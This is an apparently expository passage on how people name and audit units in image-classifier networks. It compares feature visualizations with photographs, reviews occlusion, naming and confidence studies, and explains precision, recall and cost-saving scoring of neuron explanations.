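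Even that comparison may overstate how much the reference images helped. Three of the researchers judged which patch hid more of the main object, and the 63% is the average of their separate scores. In 58 of the 180 trials there was no clear main object or they disagreed about it, and the calculation fills such gaps with random choices. Taking the majority of the three judgements instead raises the score to about 70%, higher than crowd workers achieved with any kind of reference. This shows how little the reference images added, though it doesn't prove that the rule is better, because a majority of three people has an advantage over one person.

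Participants may have used similar rules themselves. Their choices matched the eye-catching rule more closely than the centre or uniform-area rules. Agreement with the eye-catching rule was 0.40 with photographs as references and 0.27 with synthetic images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison excludes the main-object rule because too many trials had no clear answer.

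This is a particular concern in a shortcut audit, which looks for units that respond to the background. Keeping the main object visible works when a unit responds to that object but gives the wrong answer when it responds to the background. An annotator who falls back on the same rule will tend to write "duck" for a unit that responds to water. The published averages don't separate object units from background units, so synthetic images may have helped more with background units than the overall score suggests.

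### What a square patch cannot separate

The patch is too large for the experiment to test its motivating example. In a photograph of a dog, a square covering 40% of the width will often hide much of the face along with the eye. Participants who think the unit responds to the eye and participants who think it responds to the face could therefore both choose correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that patches of a fixed size and shape limit how precisely the test can cover the part that matters.

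Textures cause the opposite difficulty. If a unit responds to ripples and open water fills the photograph, most of the ripples remain visible wherever the patch goes. The two copies then activate the unit almost equally, and even someone who understood the unit perfectly would have little basis for choosing between them. The difference in activation between the two copies varied widely across trials, and people tended to do better when it was larger.

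Scores also varied more between units than between kinds of reference image. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, which were easy to spot in both the reference and query images. They did clearly worse than guessing on a unit near the start of the network. Neither its synthetic images nor its photographs showed an obvious common feature, so a different kind of image would probably not have helped an annotator.

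A grey or brown square might also disturb the network in ways unrelated to what it hides. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after adding the patch. The lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This rules out a drastic disturbance, but the test is weak because two lists can overlap even if most of their labels differ, and the labels are weak evidence of any one unit's activation.

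The experiment covers 18 units, one network and one method of making synthetic images. All four kinds of reference led to nearly the same score, so the task may also be too coarse to detect a real difference between them. The result does show that people predicted the effects of a simple change no better with synthetic images than with photographs, and an annotator would have to make such predictions. Synthetic images may still contain information about causes.

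### Whether the network treats synthetic images like photographs

A synthetic image might mislead people about what drives a unit even if they could interpret it perfectly. A unit adds up signals from thousands of units in earlier layers, and different combinations of signals can produce the same activation. A synthetic image could therefore activate a "cat" unit through combinations that photographs of cats never produce. The image would show a real cause of the unit's activation, but not what activates the unit when the classifier sorts photographs.

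In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this in InceptionV1. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so the photographs should activate some of the same units as the network processes them. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate many of those units too. The researchers made synthetic images for units in the last layer because each of those units stands for one class, so they knew which photographs to compare.

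For each layer, they listed the activations that two images produced and calculated the rank correlation between the lists. This is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They made three comparisons in every layer: between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between photographs of a class and synthetic images for that class. They then placed the last result on a scale set by the other two:

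similarity = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s stands for the average correlation in each comparison. A similarity of 1 means that the network processes the synthetic image and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. A similarity of 0 means that it processes them no more similarly than a cat photograph and a picture of a pizza. If the average correlation in one layer is 0.40 for photographs of the same class, 0.30 for photographs of different classes and 0.32 for synthetic images, the similarity is 0.02 divided by 0.10, or 0.2.

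InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and the researchers estimated that a full comparison of the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. They therefore drew ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and calculated only a sample of the correlations. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified. To reduce noise, they smoothed the results over neighbouring layers, so the curve shows the overall trend through the network more reliably than the value at any single layer.

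The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, then rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and other simple features, because a synthetic image need not have the same fine detail as a photograph. But they argue that a useful visualization should resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns. The synthetic images did not meet this standard in much of the middle of the network.

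The rise in similarity towards the end is weaker evidence of a shared path than it looks. The procedure changes the image until a unit in the last layer responds strongly, which almost guarantees some similarity just before that unit. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in late layers may arise in different ways.

They got the same result with two other similarity measures. They also tested whether any unusual image would score as low, using two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set with the same classes as ImageNet, on which standard classifiers are about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than the synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary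 unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though the synthetic images may be much more unfamiliar to the network than even NINCO's photographs.

### How much the path check proves

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this check, because it compares every activation in a layer, including any that don't contribute to the unit in question. One early layer has 802,816 activations, many of which may have little to do with recognizing a cat.

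A defender of synthetic images could also reply that some difference is to be expected. If the image for a "drake" unit shows a green head and no pond, it will not activate the units that respond to ripples and reeds, whereas most photographs of drakes will. Leaving out the pond lowers the similarity even if the image shows exactly what drives the "drake" unit. This could explain a moderate gap, but it less easily explains a similarity close to 0 in layers that respond to patterns and parts. If the synthetic image contained the features that make photographs of drakes alike, at least some of the similarity should remain.

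The check is also too easy to pass. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which all cows stand on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate much the same units as a photograph, but an annotator would probably name the unit "cow". Photographs that strongly activate a unit can mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are natural images. Passing therefore shows only that the network processes an image normally, and the annotator still has to find out which part of the image activates the unit.

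This result may not hold for the units an auditor examines. The researchers studied one network, one method and only the output units, whereas an audit usually looks at units in hidden layers. A synthetic image passes through fewer layers to reach a hidden unit, and its similarity to photographs could be higher or lower. To check, an auditor can run the same comparison on the layers below the unit, using photographs that strongly activate the unit instead of photographs of one class.

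### What a maximum can reveal about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a unit's activation on a new image from a perfect feature visualization. Here a unit is a function f that assigns an activation f(x) to every image x. The best possible visualization would give the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values.

Suppose that images differ only in how much of the picture is water. Two units each have their lowest activation, 0, when there is no water and their highest, 1, when water fills the picture. The first stays at 0 until half the picture is water, then climbs steadily to 1. The second starts climbing immediately, reaches 1 when half the picture is water, and stays there. The two units have identical visualizations, but for a photograph that is half water, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1.

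Someone who has seen only the visualizations can do no better than predict 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds far more generally. For any method of prediction D and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization for which

maxₓ | f′(x) − D(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where D(x) is the predicted activation, and f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest activations. Always predicting the midpoint already keeps the error within this limit, so the visualization guarantees no improvement over a guess that ignores what the pictures show.

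The result depends on what else is known about the unit:

| What is known about the unit | Can its activation be predicted, at least approximately? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| Its activation only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
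| Its activation is a convex function of the input, so its graph never bends downwards | No | No |
| Its activation can change only so fast as the image changes, and the limit is known | No | Only if the limit is low enough |
| Its activation is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| Its activation is a straight-line function of a single input | Yes | Yes |
| Its activation never changes | Yes | Yes |

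Under the assumptions that an auditor can realistically make, a unit's maximum and minimum guarantee almost nothing about how it responds to the images in between. Stronger guarantees exist for simpler functions. For a convex function, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half, and some linear functions of several inputs can be recovered exactly. But an image has many thousands of inputs, and a unit deep in a network is not a linear function of them.

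The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people predicted responses from synthetic images more often than chance, because it concerns the worst case and people may do well on the units that training produces. The units in the proofs are simple, so they aren't obviously unrealistic, but nobody knows how often training leads to units like them. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They add that an observer currently can't know in advance whether they will read a given unit's pictures correctly.

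The theorem's argument also applies to natural photographs, because two units can share the same top five or ten photographs and still differ on images that are only slightly less extreme. Knowing the unit's activation on many other images, especially those in the middle of its range, narrows down the possibilities.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which an earlier study had collected people's scores. They started from photographs that activated each unit strongly, changed the images step by step to raise the activation, and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. People did better on units where the direction turned less at the beginning (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). But the relationship weakened when the researchers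 included later steps, and another measure of how straight the path was was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it is too weak for choosing which units an annotator can safely name.

### Synthetic images that stay closer to photographs

The poor results in the path check come from images made with the 2017 method, which look nothing like photographs. Two later methods, MACO and feature accentuation, produce images closer to natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues did not run the path check on either, though they recommend it for any new method.

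Making a synthetic image more realistic may well bring the network's processing closer to normal, but it does not help isolate what drives a unit and may make this harder. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues warned that stronger constraints towards realism can bring back misleading correlations. In the extreme case of a cow on grass, the more the image has to look like a real photograph of a cow, the more likely it is to include grass, whatever the unit responds to.

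Accentuation partly avoids this problem because the annotator can compare the altered picture with the original and see what changed. But the method can also add things to the picture, so the comparison only suggests a cause. To confirm it, the auditor would have to change the suspected feature alone and measure the unit's activation.

### Reading a cause off a picture

An annotator who sees an eye in a synthetic image has a reason to test whether the unit responds to eyes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm an explanation of it, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes, which matters when auditing a model that someone else trained.

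An eye in a unit's synthetic image may come from the procedure that made the image rather than from the unit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding variety among a unit's synthetic images can produce unrelated details, and they give eyes as an example. Before naming such a unit "eye", an auditor should make at least one image without that reward and check whether the eye still appears. If it does, the reward can be ruled out as the cause, but other parts of the procedure could still be responsible.

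People often don't need to guess which part of a photograph affects a unit's activation. In the occlusion experiment, a computer found the right answers by moving the patch across the photograph and recording the unit's activation at every position. An auditor can do the same with the photographs that activate a unit most. Preparing all the images for the experiment, including the synthetic ones, took about 35 hours on a single graphics card.

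Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on a photograph of a duck, 9 when a patch covers the bird and 3 when the patch covers the water beside it. The name "duck" is then hard to defend, however prominent the duck is in the picture. But the measurement only locates the cause, because the patch over the water may have hidden ripples, a reflection and an area of dark green all at once. Smaller patches can narrow down the location, and the auditor can also edit one property at a time, for example by smoothing the ripples while keeping the colour.

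Until someone has made such measurements, the name should be no more specific than the evidence. If every photograph shows a dog's face and no patch has separated the eye from the rest of the face, "dog's face, possibly just the eye" is a better name than "eye". If an audit report's only evidence that a unit responds to water is a synthetic image, readers should treat "water" as a guess about what activates it.

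## Asking for a name and a confidence rating

Participants in the forced-choice experiments chose pictures and did not write names, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about naming. They show how much people learn from the pictures, but not what name an annotator would write or how far to trust it. Two other studies collected names, one using synthetic images and the other using photographs.

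### Naming panels of synthetic images

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each unit, they used a second network to generate 100 realistic images, which they arranged in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Anyone who said yes then named it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". If the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, the right answer was no.

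The panels covered 3,299 units in three layers. Two are hidden layers, which lie between the image and the output. Conv5 is the last convolutional layer, and fc6 combines information from the whole image. The third is the output layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. When at least 80% of the people who saw a panel reported an object, the researchers compared the names they gave with one another and with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

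| | conv5 | fc6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shown | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| Share of answers that were "yes" | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units for which at least 80% of people said yes | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those units, agreement among people's names | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Of those units, names that matched the class of the strongest photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

The output layer provides a check on the method, because the correct name of each unit is known. When people agreed that they saw an object there, their names nearly always matched the class. But two in five output units did not reach the 80% level, even though each was trained to detect a class. So a unit may detect something nameable even if its panel looks like nothing in particular.

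In the hidden layers, people said yes about a fifth of the time, but rarely about the same panels. Only about 11 units in conv5 and 63 in fc6 reached the 80% level. Even if everyone said yes to those units' panels, at least four-fifths of the "yes" answers in conv5 and six-sevenths in fc6 went to units below that level. An auditor who hired one annotator per unit would have recorded all of these answers as names.

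When people did agree on a name for a hidden unit, it matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly only about a third of the time in conv5 and a quarter in fc6. The conv5 figure is rough (its standard error is 14 points) because few units qualified. A mismatch doesn't prove the name wrong, since a photograph can show more than its label mentions. Still, agreement among annotators is a poor guide to whether their name fits what the unit responds to in photographs.

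One conv5 unit shows how hard it is to check a name using class labels. Everyone saw an object in its panel, and the name was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, which supports the name. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues also used more than 700,000 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly to measure how selective the units were, meaning how well each one's activation separates one class from all the others. Some hidden units had nameable pictures, but none of the hidden units they tested came close to separating a class from the rest. They concluded that a unit with a nameable picture is not necessarily selective.

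Their main example is a unit in fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. An annotator who saw those photographs would reasonably name the unit "Monarch butterfly". But the dataset contains 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and their activations cover the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, with an average of about 39. Seventy-two of them don't activate the unit at all.

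Gale and colleagues report a recall of only 5% for this unit at the level of the top 60 images, but that is about the highest possible, since 60 images can include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs. When they lowered the threshold to best balance catching Monarchs against letting in other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. That share is so high partly because Monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the photographs. If a unit responded to 95% of the Monarchs and only 5% of everything else, about 97% of the images that activated it would still show something else.

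The researchers got better evidence from a stricter measure, the percentage of a class's photographs that activate a unit more strongly than every photograph from any other class. A perfect detector would score 100%. The best hidden unit in the study, another one that favours Monarchs, scored 8%, so at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did. A single odd or mislabelled photograph could cause such a low score, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images to be wrong.

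According to Gale and colleagues, the fc6 unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. "Something often found on Monarch butterflies" would therefore be a safer name than "Monarch butterfly". The shorter name describes the top 60 photographs well, but someone who used it to predict the unit's response to a new picture of a Monarch would often be wrong.

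They asked people for simple names such as "fish", but measured selectivity for single ImageNet classes, which are often much narrower. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a unit that responded to every dog and to nothing else would deserve the name "dog" but look unselective for any one breed. The study shows that AlexNet's hidden units do not detect single classes, but it does not show whether broader names fit them. Checking whether the name "dogs" fits a unit would require testing it on dogs of all breeds.

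### Naming photographs

Zhou and colleagues got a much more favourable result with photographs. They studied two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For about 60% of the units in each layer, the worker's name fitted more than 75% of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most. In the study by Gale and colleagues, fewer than 5% of hidden units had pictures that people consistently saw as an object.

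The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues accepted any common theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines", and had workers sort each name into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The names shifted from colours and simple elements in early layers towards objects and scenes in later ones. Gale and colleagues would have counted a unit that responds to blue as a "no". Their participants looked at synthetic images, while the workers in the earlier study saw the relevant parts of real photographs.

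The studies also differ in who judged the name. Zhou and colleagues had each worker judge the name they had written, which rewards vague names. A worker who writes "outdoors" instead of "water" may have no misfits to mark and so finish sooner, though "water" is more informative about the unit. Gale and colleagues relied on several people independently reaching the same view.

For an auditor, the 60% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of units whose names fit the photographs that activate them most strongly. For the other 40%, even the person who wrote the name did not think it fit. Neither study asked people to apply their names to new pictures.

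### What a confidence rating can show

People are overconfident if their stated confidence exceeds the rate at which they are right. If an annotator says she is 90% sure of each of 100 names and 70 are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 90 are right, she is well calibrated.

In the study by Borowski and colleagues and the later forced-choice studies, participants chose a picture by clicking 1 ("not confident"), 2 ("somewhat confident") or 3 ("very confident") below it. These verbal ratings can't show calibration in the strict sense, because nobody knows what percentage a participant has in mind. For example, people who are right in 80% of the trials they rate "very confident" are well calibrated if they mean "at least three times in four", but overconfident if they mean "almost certainly".

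A three-point scale can still show whether people know when they are right. If "very confident" answers are correct more often than "not confident" ones, an auditor can use the ratings to decide which answers to check first. The ratings also allow comparisons between conditions. If "very confident" answers are correct 95% of the time for photographs and 65% for synthetic images, the rating is a much less reliable sign of a correct answer for synthetic images. And if "very confident" answers were right only half the time in a task with two options, people would be overconfident whatever they meant by "very confident".

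Confidence ratings on wrong answers are easy to misread. Suppose a participant sees 100 photographs, gets 92 right and 8 wrong, and is very confident on 70 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Only 4 of the 74 confident answers are wrong, or about 5%, even though half of the mistakes are confident. Now suppose the participant sees 100 synthetic images, gets 65 right and 35 wrong, and is very confident on 26 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. A smaller share of the mistakes is confident, 40%, but 14 of the 40 confident answers are wrong. That is 35%, the same as the overall error rate, so the rating carries no information about whether an answer is right.

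### Confidence in choices between pictures

On the trials they got right in the laboratory, participants were very confident much more often with photographs than with synthetic images (p < 0.001). They also scored higher with photographs, so their confidence was at least higher where their accuracy was higher. Borowski and colleagues plotted the ratings for wrong answers separately, as Zimmermann and colleagues later did for the occlusion experiment, but both papers give these ratings only as charts. As the invented example shows, judging whether confident answers are more often right also requires the ratings for right answers and the number of right and wrong answers.

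The clearest hint of overconfidence comes from the online replication. With synthetic images, the crowd workers seemed more confident than the laboratory participants and answered faster, but they scored only 65%, against 82% in the laboratory. We would expect overconfident people to show this combination of higher confidence and lower accuracy. It is only a hint, because Zimmermann and colleagues read the difference in confidence off the charts without reporting a statistical test, and because crowd workers may use the scale differently. However, the researchers mention higher confidence only for synthetic images, which is some evidence that the workers didn't give high ratings to everything.

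In the study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues compared how often people were correct when they gave the lowest and the highest confidence rating. With photographs, people were correct more often when they gave the highest rating for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two of the seven networks for which the researchers had made such images. An auditor therefore has some reason to trust a confident choice more than a hesitant one when annotators see photographs, but usually not when they see synthetic images.

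These participants received feedback after every trial, as did those in the original laboratory experiments, where lay people said it helped them learn new strategies. Seeing which answers were wrong also gives people a chance to adjust their confidence. Annotators who name units usually get no feedback, because nobody knows the right name. Their confidence may well be a worse guide than the participants' confidence, though these experiments can't show this.

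Borowski and colleagues also asked how convincing people found synthetic images in general. Participants saw a unit's synthetic images beside photographs that activated it strongly, and moved a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs. The three units looked easy to interpret, which should have favoured high ratings, but the average was close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely. In the second experiment, participants rated the same units again at the end, and ratings rose significantly for only one of the three.

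So people were not generally fooled by attractive pictures. In the first experiment they rated the images neither intuitive nor unintuitive, and then used them to choose correctly 82% of the time. Afterwards, some called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable. But the slider measured their opinion of synthetic images in general, and a person who is sceptical about those can still be too sure of a particular answer.

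### How far people agree with one another

If two people look at the same pictures and come to different conclusions, at least one of them is wrong or has described only part of what matters. In the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of trials on which two people gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if each had answered independently of what the pictures showed. The average kappa values were at most 0.40. If people choose each of two options equally often, p_e is 50%, so a kappa of 0.40 means two participants gave the same answer on 70% of the trials.

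People who saw ordinary photographs as references, alone or mixed with synthetic images, agreed with one another more than people who saw only synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that photographs are more familiar, so people pick up the same information from them. This is another reason to give annotators photographs, since the results then depend less on who the annotators are.

Checking that an annotator gives the same answer twice is no substitute for checking that different annotators agree. At the end of their first laboratory experiment, Borowski and colleagues repeated six trials for each kind of reference image, choosing those on which the participant had been most and least confident. Participants mostly gave the same answer as before, with both photographs and synthetic images. However, many of them remembered the trials, so their consistency may reflect memory rather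 than a fresh judgement of the pictures.

High agreement doesn't prove that a name is correct either, because a shared habit, such as looking at the main object, can lead several annotators to the same wrong name. On one unit in the occlusion experiment, participants did clearly worse than guessing, which is very unlikely unless many of them made the same mistake.

### Whether written names are overconfident

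All the confidence ratings described so far are for choices between pictures. Zhou et al. and Gale et al. collected names but report no confidence ratings for them. The public data from the study of nine networks include a confidence rating for each response, which is also a choice between pictures, so anyone can calculate how often "very confident" responses were right for a given unit or network.

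The argument that people are overconfident in the names they write therefore rests on names that fit the pictures they came from but fail on others. For example, an annotator who sees 59 butterflies among the Monarch unit's top 60 photographs and says "very confident" has judged those photographs correctly. But it would be wrong to apply that confidence to the whole unit, because many Monarchs barely activate it. The sharp fall in scores that Zimmermann and colleagues found with less extreme query images also supports this argument, since the reference images had not prepared people for the rest of the range.

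If this is the main cause, the problem comes partly from what the auditor shows annotators and partly from a question that doesn't specify what they should be confident about, so choosing more careful annotators won't fix it. "How sure are you that this unit detects butterflies?" could refer to the nine pictures on the screen, to other images that strongly activate the unit, or to every picture of a butterfly.

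It is better to ask the annotator for a number that someone can check, for example with the question "Of ten new photographs that activate this unit about as strongly as these, how many will show what you have named?" The answer is a prediction of precision. To get a prediction of recall, we can ask how many of ten photographs that show the named thing will activate the unit. A sensible annotator might be much less confident about recall for the Monarch unit. Suppose an annotator names 20 units and predicts nine out of ten for each. If 130 of the 200 photographs show the named thing, the precision is 65%, and the annotator was overconfident by 25 percentage points. This calculation needs several units, since a single bad name can be bad luck.

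### Free text or a list

Zhou and colleagues let workers write whatever they liked, because a fixed dictionary of terms could bias the answers or exclude interesting ones. This is a strong argument in an audit for shortcuts, because whoever writes a list of options has to guess beforehand what the model might rely on. An annotator who has to choose between "duck", "water" and "reeds" cannot report a photographer's watermark.

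When people answer in free text, someone has to decide which names mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues later matched the names workers gave to the categories of another dataset by hand. Gale and colleagues counted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as agreeing with each other, and as matching both the class "beer" and the class "wine glass". They say that most cases needed far less interpretation, but a stricter reader would have found less agreement in the same answers. An auditor should set the rules for grouping names before reading the answers, and the rules should be applied by someone who does not know which grouping would support the audit's conclusion.

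The wording of the question also determines what people can report. Gale and colleagues wanted to know about objects, so asking people to exclude colours and textures made sense. In a shortcut audit, the same instruction would exclude features the auditor may be looking for, such as ripples, grass or a blue background. One compromise is to collect free text first and then ask annotators to choose a broad type from a short list, as Zhou and colleagues did with their six groups.

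### Letting annotators decline to name a unit

In Gale and colleagues' study, nearly four in five answers about hidden units were "no". If the instructions had required a name for every panel, the people who gave these answers would have had to invent one, and the results would not have shown which names were invented and which were sincere. Annotators therefore need an option such as "unclear", and choosing it should not reduce their pay or take more work than writing a name.

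However, a plain "no" can mean several things. In this study, it covered panels in which people saw nothing and panels with an obvious colour or texture. Annotators might also answer "no" because they see two or three separate themes, or a resemblance they can't put into words. The auditor needs to tell these cases apart, because a unit with two clear themes needs two names, while one that nobody can describe should stay unnamed in the audit report.

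*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a large set of names collected in a way that allows for several themes per unit. Crowd workers saw the images that most activated a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence summarizing everything inside those regions. They were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. This makes workers less likely to force one theme onto a mixed set. But a worker asked to summarize everything may list a duck, a pond and some reeds without deciding which of them the images have in common.

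### Several annotators and different wordings

The same collection, MILANNOTATIONS, covers units in seven networks, and three people described each unit. To measure agreement, its creators used BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. They note that the pictures are clearer for some networks than for others. In classifiers, people used more adjectives to describe units close to the image and more nouns for units further from it. The descriptions from Zhou and colleagues' workers had similarly moved from colours to objects.

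*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduces a method for naming units automatically, reports that the three human descriptions of a unit often differ greatly and are often inaccurate. The researchers compared the outputs of several automatic methods with these descriptions and found that they could beat every method, including their own, by describing every unit with the single word "depictions".

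This does not mean that "depictions" is a good name. If three people write "ducks", "a pond" and "green plants", a word that fits any picture may be closer on average to their answers than the answers are to each other. When annotators disagree, a score based on similar wording therefore favors vague names. A sound benchmark would probably pass the simple one-word test. The ranking of the three automatic methods also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Their own method came first by two measures and last by another.

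People may also agree about a unit but word its name differently. "Pond" and "lake" would lead two people to expect nearly the same photographs, while names that look similar, such as "water" and "waterfowl", would lead them to expect different ones. To find out whether two names differ in meaning, an auditor can give both to a third person who has seen none of the unit's pictures and ask which photographs in a new set fit each name. If the two selections are nearly the same, the auditor can treat the names as one. If they differ, the auditor can run the photographs that fit only one of the names through the network.

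## Testing a name on images the annotator has not seen

A name that fits the photographs that activate a unit most strongly can still be wrong about the rest of the dataset, because those photographs may show only one of several things the unit responds to. The unit's weaker activations may also have a different cause, which could be one reason people's scores dropped sharply with less extreme query images.

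The name also depends on which images the auditor has. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model with a unit named "lung opacity" that really responds to one hospital's markings. If all the X-rays of opaque lungs in the dataset come from that hospital, the unit's top images will support the wrong name. X-rays from several hospitals could reveal the mistake.

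### Precision and recall at two thresholds

In an invented example, a dataset contains 50,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show water. An annotator looks at a unit's top 60 photographs, sees water in 54 of them and names the unit "water". An auditor then checks the top 2,000 and finds water in only 400.

| Photographs above the threshold | Showing water | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 90% | 5.4% |
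| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 40% |

As with the Monarch butterfly unit, recall is bound to be low when only 60 photographs are above the threshold. The fall in precision is more serious. Only 346 of the 1,940 photographs ranked 61 to 2,000 show water, or about 18%.

The name has some value, since water is ten times as common in the top 2,000 photographs as in the whole dataset. But the auditor should now look at the 1,600 photographs in the top 2,000 that show no water. If many of them show brushed metal, the unit needs either a second name or a broader one, such as "shiny surfaces". The auditor should also check the 600 photographs of water below the threshold. If most of them show still water, "ripples" may be a better name.

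The right threshold depends on how strongly the unit has to respond before it affects the model's answers, so an auditor should report precision and recall at several thresholds.

### Scoring a name with 90 photographs

Checking 2,000 photographs for every name is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score a name using only 90 photographs chosen from the whole dataset. Earlier crowd evaluations mostly showed people a unit's top images and asked how well the name fitted them. This measures precision at a very high threshold, although Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall.

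Their own score is the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named thing, which needs no threshold:

ρ = average of [ (a(x) − μ_a) · (c(x) − μ_c) ] / (σ_a · σ_c)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, and c(x) is 1 if the image shows the named thing and 0 if it doesn't. The averages of a and c over the dataset are μ_a and μ_c, and their standard deviations are σ_a and σ_c. The score is 0 if the name gives no information about the activation and 1 if it predicts the activation perfectly. If we treat the invented water unit as on for its top 2,000 photographs and off for the rest, its score is about 0.26.

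Oikarinen and colleagues used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Each rating cost 0.4 cents, so having three people rate every photograph would cost $600 per name. A random sample would be cheaper but might include no examples of the named thing. Each ImageNet class has only 50 photographs in this set, so a sample of 90 would miss a given class about nine times in ten.

The researchers therefore chose photographs by importance sampling, which picks the informative ones more often and corrects for this afterwards. The chance of picking a photograph was proportional to

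| ã(x) · c̃(x) + ε |

where ã is the activation and c̃ is a computer's estimate of whether the photograph shows the named thing. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a piece of text fits an image. The small constant ε gives every photograph some chance of selection. A photograph that was 20 times as likely to enter the sample as under random selection then counts for one-twentieth as much in the score.

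This method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about one-thirtieth of the photographs. Choosing photographs by activation alone worked less well, but still better than random sampling. It is useful when an auditor suspects a cue that SigLIP can't recognize.

### Combining unreliable ratings

People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. That error rate is a serious problem when the named thing is rare. In the invented dataset, one person rating every photograph at that error rate would correctly mark 870 of the 1,000 photographs of water and wrongly mark 6,370 of the other 49,000, so only 12% of the photographs marked "water" would show water.

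To combine several ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule. They started with a prior π, the probability that a photograph shows the named thing before anyone has rated it, and updated it:

P(shown | ratings) = L₁π / [ L₁π + L₀(1 − π) ]

L₁ is the probability of getting these ratings if the photograph shows the thing, and L₀ is the probability of getting them if it doesn't. If two people both answer yes and the prior is 1%, the probability that the photograph shows the thing is only 31%, because mistakes are common compared with real examples. With a prior of 50%, it is 98%. If one person answers yes and the other no, their ratings cancel out and the probability stays equal to the prior.

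The researchers tried using the same 1% prior for every photograph and using SigLIP to set a separate prior for each one. With SigLIP's priors, they needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. With the fixed prior, the method did about as well as a majority vote. The reduction therefore comes mainly from SigLIP's priors rather than from a better way of combining human ratings.

This could hide the features an auditor is looking for. If SigLIP misses the ripples in a photograph and sets the prior to 0.1%, the lowest the researchers allowed, two people who both see the ripples raise the probability to only 4%. The formula also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which isn't true if, for example, they both misunderstand "ground beetle".

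Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of testing 1,000 names by a factor of 150, from $108,000 to $720, with similar accuracy. Having three people rate every photograph for each name would have cost about $600,000.

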